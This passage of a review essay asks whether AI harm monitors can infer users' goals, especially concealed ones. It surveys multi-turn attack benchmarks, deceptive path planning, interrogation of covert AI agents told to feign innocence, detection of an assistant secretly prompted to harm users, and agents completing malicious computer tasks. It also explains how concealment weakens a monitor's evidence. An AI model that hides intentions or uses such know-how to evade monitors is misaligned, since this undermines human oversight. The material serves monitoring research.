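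Mishra and colleagues then tested CRA-Net on the CoSafe attacks, which they describe as written by people, and on 222 ordinary chats of equal length. CRA-Net had been trained only on their generated conversations. It reached an AUC of 0.919, but at the threshold set on those conversations it caught only 21% of the attacks, while flagging 2% of the chats. Qwen3Guard, a safety model that reads the whole conversation, reached 0.997, and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695. A model could not use length to separate the attacks from the chats, but it could still use topic, because the attacks are about dangerous subjects and Mishra and colleagues had filtered the ordinary chats to remove unsafe keywords.

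### Inferring a goal or counting sensitive topics

A monitor could achieve many of these results just by detecting that a conversation keeps touching on passwords, weapons or private individuals, without inferring what anyone wants. DeepContext's results and the transfer test with CoSafe can't rule this out, because in each case the harmful conversations came from different sources than the benign ones.

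The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues is harder to judge. Its benign conversations are ordinary tasks of the same shape as the harmful ones, and some begin with nearly the same request. Yet a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message reached an AUC of 0.90, which means that many harmful conversations must contain at least one step that looks bad by itself. In the check on 50 conversations, the monitor that judges the whole sequence already had an AUC of 0.885 after eight messages, or about two requests. An innocent-looking opening should give much weaker evidence than that. The opening requests probably already differ between the two groups, though the monitor could instead be remarkably good at anticipating a goal from two requests. Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused to go on (described in a later section), which again suggests that they were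 reacting to the subject.

One of Chen's prompts makes goal recognition explicit by having the monitor list up to five hypotheses about the user's goal, each with a probability that it is harmful. The highest probability is the score. With Gemma, this prompt had an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.958 for the simplest prompt plus an instruction to reason first. With Qwen3.6 27B, the figures were 0.965 and 0.962. Listing candidate goals made almost no difference. Perhaps the models already infer the user's goal without being told to, or perhaps the test doesn't require it.

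GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on the conversations with benign twins is the best evidence that a monitor can do more than count disclosed details, since counting ranked the aggregation cases backwards. The model must have used the meaning of the conversation. It may not have inferred a goal, though, because a rule that treats questions about famous people as safe and questions about unknown people as risky would also solve the aggregation cases. In the fragmentation cases, the last message asks the assistant to put the pieces together, which may reveal the goal without any inference from the earlier messages.

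None of the three benchmarks includes users who ask the same questions for different reasons, such as a stalker and someone hiding from a violent former partner. A monitor that only counts topics would give those two conversations almost the same score, so such pairs would test whether a monitor infers goals.

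## Does skill at reading open goals carry over to goals the user hides?

A recogniser can miss a goal for three reasons. It may have seen too few questions. The questions may fit several goals equally well, as when a stalker and someone hiding from a violent former partner ask the same things. Or the user may have chosen the questions to mislead an observer.

When a recogniser has seen too few questions to identify a user's goal, seeing more of the conversation makes up for the shortage. When several goals lead users to ask the same questions, the recogniser needs a different kind of question to tell the goals apart. Neither remedy is reliable against a user who chooses what the recogniser sees, because that user can avoid asking any question that would reveal their goal.

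In most of the results so far, goals are hard to recognize only because evidence is scarce or the goals overlap. Gusmão and colleagues, for example, removed actions at random, and the people in their problems never chose actions to mislead anyone.

The stalking example shows how much deliberate hiding can cost. In the earlier calculation, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a likelihood ratio of three, the probability of stalking passed one half after nine questions. Suppose instead that the stalker asks mostly what harmless users ask, so that each question is only 1.2 times as likely from a stalker. The odds after *n* questions are then

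(1 / 9,999) × 1.2ⁿ

and they reach even odds only at the 51st question. At a ratio of 1.1 it would take 97. After nine questions at 1.2, the probability is about 0.05%, compared with 66% when the user makes no effort to hide.

A perfect recogniser that knew these ratios exactly would do no better. A model's low score on hidden goals therefore does not prove that it reasons badly about them, since the conversation may contain less evidence. Unrelated requests mixed into a harmful sequence have a ratio of about one and barely change the odds, which may be why they reduced the monitors' performance so little in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. A misleading question has a ratio below one, so it makes the user look more innocent.

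### Hiding the true goal and suggesting a false one

Planning researchers study concealment with routes on a map, where they can calculate what an observer should believe at every step. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations. An observer calculates the probability of each destination with Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison, and will send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear.

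A step is truthful if the observer rates the real destination above every other, and deceptive otherwise. The convoy can hide the real goal by keeping at least one other destination as probable as the real one, or suggest a false goal by making a decoy more probable. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) calls the first ambiguity and the second exaggeration. An observer facing ambiguity may still guess right, but one who believes in the decoy sends the assassin to the wrong place.

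On a map, neither kind of deception can last until the end. Masters and Sardina prove that every route becomes truthful within a certain distance of the real goal, and they give a lower bound for that distance. Let *a* be the shortest distance from the start to the real goal, *b* the distance from the start to a decoy, and *c* the distance between the two. Then

r = (c + a − b) / 2

and the smallest value of r over all the decoys is the bound. If both destinations are 10 km from the start and 6 km apart, r is 3 km, so the convoy can get within 3 km of its goal before the observer must favour it. If the destinations are only 2 km apart, r is 1 km. The closer together two goals lie, the later the observer can tell them apart. A process server and a stalker are close in this sense, since both need to know where somebody will be.

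Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning a deceptive route with the shortest route on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three extra candidate goals. The table shows how often the observer had failed to rank the real goal above all the others, measured at three points before every route must become truthful.

| Route | Average length | A tenth of the way | Halfway | Nine tenths |
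|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% |
| Visit the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go straight to the tipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% |
| Same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% |
| Cheapest route with no truthful step before the tipping point | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tipping point is where the real goal and the decoy are equally probable. Even on the shortest routes, which involved no attempt to deceive, the observer could not identify the real goal at the halfway point in 40% of the problems. That 40% comes from goals that happen to lie in the same direction, and the rise to 100% comes from deception.

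The 100% figures are unsurprising because Masters and Sardina planned those routes against the same recogniser they then used to test them. The route lengths are more informative. A route that visits the decoy is 74% longer than the shortest possible route, while the shortest fully deceptive route is only 15% longer. A deceiver can therefore take a fairly direct route that looks purposeful for most of the way.

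An observer watching a convoy also eventually sees where it arrives, but an assistant may never see what a user does with its answers. A user who already has enough information can stop asking while the estimated probability of a harmful goal is still low.

### Why the assumption of efficient behaviour misleads

Masters and Sardina use a version of the recogniser that assumes people take short routes, so its probabilities depend only on the start and the current position, not on the path between them. For each goal, it subtracts the distance between the start and the goal from the distance still to go, and rates the goals with the lowest results as most probable. If the convoy drives through the decoy without stopping and sets off for the real goal, a person would conclude at once that the decoy was not the destination, but the recogniser keeps rating the decoy as more probable until the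 tipping point.

Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive, meaning that it does not expect deception. They consider this reasonable for a first encounter but expect that an observer who met the same deceiver repeatedly would adapt. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies repeated encounters.

Ramírez and Geffner's formula can become more confident about somebody's goal, rather than less, when they behave oddly. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows this with a walker on a grid with three goals. The walker heads efficiently for one of them, then starts going round in loops that return to the same square. When the constant β, which sets how strongly the formula assumes efficiency, is low, the leading goal's probability rises from 42% on the first visit to the square to 48% on the tenth,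 even though the loops are not evidence for that goal.

Their remedy lets β fall as behaviour becomes less efficient. For each goal, they divide the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes what the observer has seen. The highest of these ratios is the rationality measure, which equals 1 when the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal and is lower otherwise. They set β to this measure raised to a power, which is 2 in their example. The leading goal's probability now starts at 98% and falls to 58% on the second visit and 34% on the tenth, about the one third that guessing would give. The ranking of the goals stays the same. Masters and Sardina suggest that a sharp drop in confidence could flag possible deception.

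Flagging inefficient behaviour would catch clumsy deceivers. In the 2017 experiment, though, the shortest fully deceptive route was on average 15% longer than the shortest route overall. That gives a rationality measure of roughly 0.87 by the end and a β of about 0.75, so the recogniser would hardly lower its confidence. In a conversation, this check would also flag harmless users, because someone who turns from photo backgrounds to a pasta recipe and back looks as inefficient as a deceiver.

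### The argument for transfer

People who expect the skill to carry over can argue that recognising a hidden goal takes the same inference as recognising an open one, with only the likelihoods changed, and that a good model of how people think already includes people who deceive. The main reply is that assistants learn to take stated purposes at face value, because they learn from cooperative conversations in which users mostly say what they want and mean it.

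The claim about inference is correct in that Bayes' rule is the same for open and hidden goals. But a high score on open goals does not show that a model uses anything like Bayes' rule. In the persuasion test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o could have earned its near-perfect score on Bob's goal just by repeating his opening message. That shortcut fails when a user gives a false reason. The reply is therefore sound, but only against models that earned their scores this way, and we cannot tell from the scores which models those are.

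It is also true that only the likelihoods change, but the new likelihoods are hard to obtain. When somebody hides a goal successfully, the conversation looks harmless and nobody labels it otherwise, so written records of deception come mostly from deceivers who got caught. Users who hide their goals also choose questions based on what they expect the observer to think, so the likelihoods shift as observers improve.

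A rough calculation shows how far an observer can get by allowing for deceivers. Suppose the user asks four questions that harmless users ask three times as often as open stalkers do. An observer who has only open stalkers in mind divides the odds of stalking by 81. Another observer believes that half of all stalkers hide their goal, and that those who hide ask exactly what harmless users ask. For this observer the combined ratio is

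½ × (1/81) + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.51

so the odds only halve, and however many such questions follow, they never fall below half the base rate. The observer avoids false reassurance but has learned nothing that points to harm. Masters and Sardina cite a similar argument by the control theorist João Hespanha, that an observer who does not know what to believe must decide as if she had observed nothing. For a chat assistant, deciding as if it had observed nothing means going back to the base rate.

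The same reasoning applies to a stated purpose. If harmful users claim a good reason as readily as harmless users do, the claim has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the odds that the user is harmful. An assistant that becomes much less suspicious after such a claim is acting as if only honest people would make it.

The claim that a good model of minds includes deceivers seems the strongest of the three. Novels, court reports and warnings about scams describe people who hide what they want, and a language model has probably read a great many of them. Masters and Sardina also mention an experiment in which people drew a route while imagining that they were under surveillance. The researchers counted 38 recognisable strategies, a large repertoire but one that a model could learn. But a narrator usually points out the deceiver, as in the scene with Mr Zhao and his rivals. An assistant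 with cooperative habits might therefore know how deceivers behave but seldom suspect one without a hint. Two experiments with hidden intentions bear on this possibility.

### Questioning an agent about its purpose

Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, built a moderator called Bot-Mod for Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. An agent's human operator gives it instructions that the other participants can't see. Bot-Mod considers five possible intents. Taking part in the discussion for its own sake is the only harmless one. The other four are covert advertising, pushing a political or ideological agenda, coaxing others into revealing information, and spam.

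The moderator, a language model called Qwen3-8B, first reads the agent's post and assigns a starting probability to each intent. It then asks up to three questions based on techniques for interviewing suspects. One is an unexpected question about how the agent did its work, another is a request for checkable details, and the last is a confident claim about the agent's aim, with an invitation to correct it.

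How Bot-Mod reads the answers is the most interesting part. It does not ask whether an answer sounds innocent. For each of the five intents, it gives the moderator model instructions to pursue that intent and measures how probable the agent's exact words would then be. The update is

P(new) ∝ P(old) · exp(w · [s − m])

where *s* is the average log-probability of the words under that intent, *m* is the average for answers by other agents to the same kind of question, and *w* is a weight that the researchers fitted on training data. Subtracting *m* matters because some intents make any answer look likely. This is Bayes' rule with a language model supplying the likelihoods. Bot-Mod flags the agent if the four harmful intents together reach one half.

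Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on posts and comments by agents instructed to pursue a harmful intent covertly, and by agents with no hidden aim. They ran the agents on three small models, including the one that served as moderator. For comparison, they had the same moderator model act as a judge that read the same questions and answers and gave a verdict. In a further test, they told the harmful agents to behave innocently whenever a moderator questioned them. The table separates Moltbook communities used to tune the system from communities new to it.

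| How the moderator used the answers | Communities | Harmful agents caught | Caught when told to act innocent | Harmless agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under each intent | Familiar | 67.2% | 70.6% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood under each intent | New | 58.2% | 62.6% | 7.0% |
| Verdict as a judge | Familiar | 63.9% | 52.6% | 14.0% |
| Verdict as a judge | New | 69.9% | 57.0% | 15.4% |

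When the agents acted innocent, the judge caught 11 to 13 percentage points fewer of them, and Al-Lawati and colleagues conclude that it accepted the claimed innocence. The likelihood method caught slightly more than before, which they attribute to agents answering less like genuine participants when they abruptly protest their innocence. Both methods used the same model, so the model had the information needed to reject the claim but did not use it when acting as the judge.

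In the new communities, the judge caught more of the harmful agents than the likelihood method did, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms. A flag from the likelihood method multiplies the odds that an agent has harmful intent by about seven or eight, and a flag from the judge multiplies them by about 4.5. Roughly 43% of the test agents were harmful. If only one in 10,000 were, fewer than one in a thousand flagged agents would be harmful under either method.

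Asking questions raised Bot-Mod's combined score in the familiar communities from 0.610, using the starting probabilities alone, to 0.736. The score covers both the flag and the type of intent, and 1 is perfect. The gain was larger for short comments than for longer posts, as one would expect if the questions make up for missing evidence. The unexpected question and the confident claim produced most of the gain, and the request for checkable details added almost nothing.

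Coaxing others into revealing information was the hardest intent to recognise. The agents' answers gave little evidence of it in familiar communities and slightly misleading evidence in new ones, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio near or below one. This intent is also the one most like that of a user who collects facts about a person.

Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested Bot-Mod, without retuning, on simulated LinkedIn conversations in which an attacker poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding officer to extract information. Its F1 score for telling attackers from harmless agents was 0.867, compared with 0.795 for the best competing method. The result is encouraging because it comes from conversations rather than posts.

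It is less clear whether the method would work on people. It assumes that the moderator's word probabilities resemble those of whatever wrote the answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues support this assumption by citing research that language models represent things more similarly as they grow, but that doesn't show the assumption holds for a human who is lying. Bot-Mod can also seek evidence by asking questions, whereas an assistant usually waits for the user's next message. Finally, the study has no agents that pursue the same four aims openly, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from concealment.

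### Finding a hidden intention in harmless answers

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses a similar comparison of likelihoods on a harder case, where the hidden intention belongs to an AI assistant, not a user. Amram gave Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, a system prompt (standing instructions that a user doesn't see) with the premise that it secretly wants to harm the user but has no opportunity, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The assistant then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over $20 too much in change. Amram removed any answer that mentioned harm or secrets, and any that a judge model could distinguish from an ordinary reply.

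What remained looked innocuous, and Amram reports being unable to see any intention in it. The detector was a base model, the version that exists after learning to predict text but before the training that turns it into an assistant. It scored each answer as the continuation of a transcript with one of two introductions. One described an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and the other an assistant that just reads each message and replies. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, added up over several answers:

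Λ = Σ [log P(answer | harmful introduction) − log P(answer | neutral introduction)]

Over 30 answers, this method separated the secretly harmful assistant from one without the prompt with an AUC of 0.94. The alternative was to show a model both candidate prompts with each answer and ask which assistant had written it. GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.48, about chance. The assistant version of Olmo, which had generated the answers, reached 0.36, so it tended to attribute the ordinary answers to the secretly harmful assistant.

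All 30 answers are needed because each one carries little evidence. In a similar test, assistants were instructed to love either owls or trains, and Amram asked them to continue sequences of numbers. One sequence gave an AUC of 0.62 and 30 gave 0.96. In theory, 30 independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as one sequence, should give about 0.95, so the weak signs accumulated as predicted. However, Amram's answers came from 30 separate questions, and a single conversation seldom provides that many independent clues.

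Part of the 0.94 may reflect the presence of a special prompt more than its content. An introduction saying only that the assistant "has a hidden intention", with no opportunity to act on it, scored 0.95, but it also perfectly separated the owl-loving assistant, which had no hidden intention, from the ordinary one. The comparison between two secret prompts is therefore more informative. Against an assistant that secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend, the specific introductions reached 0.88, while the better of the two models that Amram asked for a verdict reached 0.64. When Amram offered six candidate prompts at once, the base model picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing. The models that gave verdicts stayed at chance, and GPT-4.1 chose the assistant without a special prompt for 91% of the answers.

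That last habit resembles taking people at face value, but the experiment does not show that training on cooperative conversations caused it. The assistant version of Olmo did best when it scored the answers by likelihood using the real prompts, although this gave it an advantage that no outside observer would have. The information was still in the model after assistant training, but its verdicts did not reflect it. Bot-Mod's results fit this, since its moderator was also a trained assistant and did well when it scored likelihoods. A model may therefore have knowledge that applies to deceivers, even if its answers don't show it.

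Neither experiment involved a human user. A system prompt slightly shifts a language model's word choices, and another model trained on similar text can detect the shift. A stalker's wording doesn't come from such a prompt, and the base model may not capture stalkers' phrasing as well. Amram also notes that the models are small, the intention came from a prompt rather than training, the detector needs a written list of candidates, and its raw scores overstate the evidence.

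### Predicting a rule-breaker

Researchers can use games to study opponents who have their own motives. In an inspection game, one player decides whether to follow a rule and the other decides whether to check. A rule-breaker gains by being hard to predict, so they have no incentive to make their plans clear to the inspector.

Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, tested several recent models on this game and on a second one in which the model predicts a player's choices. The players' choices reflected motives such as greed and dislike of risk. The best models predicted individual actions almost as well as people did, but they did not get more accurate over repeated rounds, while people learned from the pattern. In the inspection game, people also worked out a player's motive and used it to predict what that player would do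 in a new situation, but the models did not.

A recogniser that carries nothing from one round to the next would have trouble connecting the four stalking questions. The models that Shrestha and colleagues tested guessed players' next actions well but were poor at identifying the reasons behind them, which is close to what critics of transfer would predict. This is not direct evidence on concealment, though, because the paper does not describe the players as hiding their motives, and they had no special reason to do so.

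*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports more favourable results for language models in the same kind of game. GPT-5's average payoff did not differ significantly from people's, and neither did GPT-4.1's when it was told to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. Predicting first raised payoffs across the models.

The two studies may not conflict, because payoffs only loosely measure how well a player reads an opponent. If a rule-breaker mixes the two choices at the right rates, every strategy earns the inspector the same average payoff, however well the inspector understands the rule-breaker. Shrestha and colleagues ask about motives more directly, so their result is stronger evidence about hidden goals. The benefit of predicting first still matters for monitors, because it is another case of a model not using an ability it had until told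 to.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests the same models on the same goals in both open and concealed form. Bot-Mod and Amram's detector deal only with hidden intentions, and the planning and persuasion tests cover only open or unstated ones. Comparing results across studies can't show whether the skill carries over, because the subjects, models and lists of candidates all differ.

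The map experiment comes closest to the design needed to answer this question, because each of its 50 problems has one honest route and four deceptive ones to the same goal. Masters and Sardina used it to study routes, but researchers could describe those 250 routes to language models, a few steps at a time, and ask for a probability for each possible goal. This test would take little work and would show whether the models that best infer goals from honest routes are also the hardest to mislead, though it would provide little evidence about conversation.

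A fuller experiment could use harmless secrets, such as a surprise party. Volunteers would each get a goal and a list of facts to obtain from an assistant. Some would state the goal, some would just ask their questions, and some would earn a bonus if readers of the conversation failed to guess the goal. Others would need similar facts for an ordinary dinner or a work event, so that the subject alone did not reveal the goal. After every message, each model and human reader would assign probabilities to the same candidate goals.

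A model may score lower on hidden goals because it is less skilled at reading them or because the conversation contains less evidence, and the two causes are hard to separate. Concealment should lower even a perfect recogniser's score, as the fall in the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.2 shows. Experimenters could add simulated users who pick each question with known probabilities, calculate the exact answer from Bayes' rule, and measure how far each model falls short of it on open goals and on hidden ones. If the shortfall is about the same for both, the skill carries over, but if it is much larger for hidden goals, the model was relying on the user's cooperation.

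Small variations would test the reply about cooperative training. Experimenters could compare conversations that include a false statement of purpose with copies that omit it, and check whether the statement shifts the model's probabilities more than it shifts the exact answer. They could also run a base model and the assistant built from it on the same conversations, measuring each model's view both by asking for a verdict and by scoring likelihoods. This would show whether any credulity comes from the assistant training or from the way of asking, which Amram's comparison does not separate.

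Even so, volunteers who hide their goals for a bonus may do so less skilfully than people with something to lose, and they would have no practice against the particular model. A good result would therefore set only an upper limit on how well the skill works against a determined user, but a bad one would be enough to show that scores on open goals can't substitute for scores on hidden ones.

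## Does the ability grow with model size and reasoning, and does harm detection keep pace?

If models get better at reading goals as they grow, some of the weaknesses described so far may disappear without anyone working on them. But "scaling" can mean three different changes: building a model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), having a model write more reasoning before it answers, or training a model of the same size with better data and methods. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in all three ways, so comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 can't show which change mattered. Small models can also do well on goal recognition. GPT-OSS-20B outscored GPT-5.4, possibly because it wrote far more reasoning.

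### More parameters

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 downloadable models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. Each model read a message such as "Set an alarm for 7am" and had to choose the right label from a list of 7 to 150. The overall score averages accuracy across eight datasets, which range from banking enquiries to messages sent to a mattress shop.

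Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, gave theory-of-mind questions to some of the same models, from Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2.5 family. The questions are about stories like Sally and Anne's, but the hardest ones nest four beliefs, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

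The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of parameters. All the theory-of-mind scores are for instruct models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions.

| Test | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification, base models | 20.5 | 41.6 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| Intent classification, instruct models | 27.4 | 46.2 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
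| Theory of mind, none to four nested beliefs (Hi-ToM) | 30.3 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 52.2 |
| Theory of mind, four nested beliefs only | 23.8 | 25.2 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Theory of mind, varied stories (ExploreToM) | 60.5 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 59.4 |
| Four nested beliefs, after training on 3,200 examples | 88.2 | 86.2 | 92.7 | 94.0 |

In intent classification, doubling the size of a base model adds about 13 points at the small end and 5 at the large end. Instruct models stop improving at 3 billion parameters. (The 1.5-billion instruct model's score is not quite comparable, because it answered a larger set of banking questions than the others did.)

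Part of this ceiling comes from the labels. On messages to a voice assistant, the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was confusing a request to play music with a question about music. Models of all sizes and from many developers made this mistake, so Ganesh and colleagues attribute it to overlapping labels, which a larger model can't fix.

The theory-of-mind scores have no common trend. They rise with size on Hi-ToM, barely move on the hardest questions, and end about where they started on ExploreToM. The last row suggests that the tests themselves partly explain this. Lu and colleagues trained the models on questions with at most three nested beliefs, giving them the correct answers but no reasoning. The smallest model then got 88.2% of the four-belief questions right, while GPT-4o, without this training, got 46.2%. It seems unlikely that 3,200 examples taught such a small model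 to follow four people's beliefs. Lu and colleagues suspect that the generated stories contain patterns that give away the answers. If so, the untrained models' scores may partly measure how well they notice those patterns.

For harm detection, the nearest equivalent is a test by Pramod and colleagues, who ran three of their monitors on Qwen3.5 models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. When an agent refused a harmful request, the monitor that judges the whole sequence gave a suspicion score of 6.9 out of 10 on the 2-billion model and between 8.0 and 9.3 on the larger models. A refusal does no harm, so the smallest model came closest to the right answer. It may just react less to dangerous subjects, in which case extra size makes a monitor more sensitive to them without making it better at telling harm from talk of harm.

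One score for one kind of message is not enough to show a trend. Larger monitors also have little room to improve their AUC on this benchmark, because Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen3.6 27B, both from 2026, already reach about 0.96 with the better prompts. They could improve more on timing, since the best monitor's first flag fell inside the harm window in only half of the harmful conversations.

### More reasoning before the answer

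Switching a model's reasoning on and off isolates its effect better than comparing two models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude this way. Claude scored 100% on the Sally and Anne stories with or without reasoning. On stories with many details to remember, it scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

They also wrote 14 new questions that alter familiar stories, as Ullman did with the transparent bag. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes "nike shoes" on the label himself and then reads it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the experimenters asked why, it corrected itself.

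The three-point gap comes entirely from six questions on which Claude without reasoning got half marks, which the experimenters gave for a nearly correct explanation or a mistake the model later corrected. This supports their interpretation that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. It also resembles Amram's result, in which a model's verdicts left out information the model had. But 14 questions is a small sample, and de Haan and colleagues say they cannot quantify the effect.

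Reasoning didn't help with four questions in which an object was in plain view, for example on top of a suitcase instead of inside it. In its reasoning, Claude identified one of these as a classic false-belief task, and it gave the answer to the classic story. GPT-5 (2025), at its highest reasoning setting, got half marks on two of the four questions and zero on the other two.

De Haan and colleagues also report scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for two OpenAI models, o3-mini (January 2025) and o1 (December 2024), at three levels of reasoning effort. The table's first two rows are about a person moving around a home, and the last two about stories like Sally and Anne's.

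| Question | GPT-4o | o3-mini low | o3-mini medium | o3-mini high | o1 low | o1 medium | o1 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person believe? | 74.5 | 71.6 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.1 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| What is the person's goal? | 39.8 | 37.8 | 42.9 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 60.2 | 59.2 |
| Where will a mistaken person look? | 38.5 | 62.5 | 90.5 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Where will a correctly informed person look? | 80.5 | 65.5 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 37.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |

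More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score on belief questions from 71.6% to 97.1%, but its score on goal questions rose by only seven points. The goal questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and o3-mini scored below that at every effort level. The models may have followed a misleading feature of the questions. o1 did better than guessing on goals, but extra effort hardly changed its score. These results are the most direct evidence here on recognizing goals, and they suggest that reasoning helps less with goals than with beliefs.

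The last two rows show a problem that could also affect harm detection. As o3-mini reasoned more, it became nearly perfect at predicting mistaken people but much worse at predicting well-informed ones, and its average stayed at about 64%. It seems to have become more likely to assume that people are mistaken, whether or not they were. A monitor could become more likely to suspect people in the same way, and this would look like progress on a test made up only of harmful conversations. However, o1 got better at predicting well-informed people as its reasoning effort rose.

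In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, more reasoning improved timing more than detection. Adding a step-by-step reasoning instruction to Chen's simplest prompt barely changed Gemma's AUC but raised the share of first flags inside the harm window from 14% to 26%, using the most favourable threshold for each prompt. Both prompts let the model write some reasoning before its score, so the comparison is between a little reasoning and more.

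*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares monitors that can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions with monitors that see only its actions. The agents operate a computer by typing commands, and 52 of their tasks are malicious, such as stealing passwords or disabling a firewall. The monitors typically caught 65% to 85% of these tasks, and somewhat fewer when they saw only the commands.

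This gain differs because the monitor has more evidence but doesn't necessarily think for longer. Monitors that saw the agent's reasoning also saw the user's instruction, and some instructions stated the harmful purpose outright. In one example, an agent copies pictures into another folder. When the monitor saw only the commands, which look like a backup, it judged them harmless. When it also saw the reasoning and an instruction that mentioned unauthorised copying, it flagged the task. The comparison is therefore closer to one between a stated goal and an unstated one. The loss from seeing only the commands was modest, so the commands must often have revealed the harm by themselves. In rare cases, reading the reasoning made a monitor over-analyse a harmful action and judge it harmless.

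Extra computation by the monitor also helped. Tian and colleagues improved detection by up to 13% by having monitors summarise each step and then judge a report built from the summaries. Claude 4 Sonnet gained more from this than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Newer training

At a fixed size, newer training makes a large difference to intent classification. Among base models of about seven billion parameters, BLOOM (2022) scored 19.2%, Pythia (2023) 13.0% and Qwen2.5 (2024) 60.0%. The smallest Qwen2.5 base model has about a fourteenth as many parameters, yet it scored higher than both older models.

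Theory of mind improved less consistently. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* compares versions of Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral AI's models released between July 2023 and October 2024. Each score is the probability that a model gives to the correct one of two answers. Reading comprehension improved in all three series. The ability to predict what a deceived person will do improved in Mistral's series but declined in the other two.

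Two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct appear in both this study and the one by Ganesh and colleagues, so the gains can be compared directly. Between September 2023 and May 2024, the model's score rose from 52.3% to 66.0% on intent classification and from 0.76 to 0.86 on reading comprehension. Its score for understanding hints moved only from 0.60 to 0.61, and its score on questions about deceived people fell from 0.34 to 0.30. The hinting test has only 14 questions, so it could miss a modest gain, but it shows no sign of a gain as large as the one in intent classification.

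The study also compared five base models with versions that had further training in answering questions and following safety policies. This training improved reading comprehension in all five pairs and understanding of hints in four, but it lowered scores on questions about deceived people in every pair, by 0.05 to 0.16. In one of these questions, Lisa buys a herbal tea whose maker has not disclosed that it is toxic. The correct answer is that she will drink it, because she doesn't know, rather than return it and report the company.

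A model that has learned to recommend the safe action might choose the second answer because it is what Lisa ought to do. Nobody tested this explanation. The experimenters also didn't use the chat format from the further training, which may have lowered the further-trained models' scores. Still, this is the only one of these tests involving deliberate concealment, and the models scored lower on it after the further training.

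Tian and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) caught modestly more of the malicious tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Their measure counts only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. The newer model may have become better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, or just more likely to flag any task, as o3-mini became more likely to assume that people are mistaken.

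Tian and colleagues also argue that newer models are more dangerous as agents, which would mean that detection has to improve to keep pace, but the danger did not rise steadily with each new model in their results. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the malicious tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro 85%, a difference of three tasks out of 52. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet completed fewer than 3.7, and GPT-5 completed 42% compared with GPT-4o's 58%, because both newer models refused more often.

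The most recent monitor in these studies is GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, which Pramod and colleagues ran on the same conversations as the smaller models. They used a single Luna score for each message but averaged five scores for the models they ran themselves. Luna's scores are therefore noisier, and a small difference between it and an older monitor could come from this difference in procedure.

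### Why the gains are hard to compare

Larger and more recently trained models are clearly better at classifying intent, at least up to a point. Gains in inferring goals and recognizing deception are smaller and less regular. The harm-detection studies used different models from the studies of intent and theory of mind, so together they can't show whether a model that improved at intent recognition or theory of mind also improved at harm detection.

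Equal gains in points can also mean very different reductions in error, depending on the measure. When Gemma judged the whole sequence, its AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.96, which cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 10% to 4%. The Qwen2.5 base model gained six points in intent classification between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but this removed only about one error in eight.

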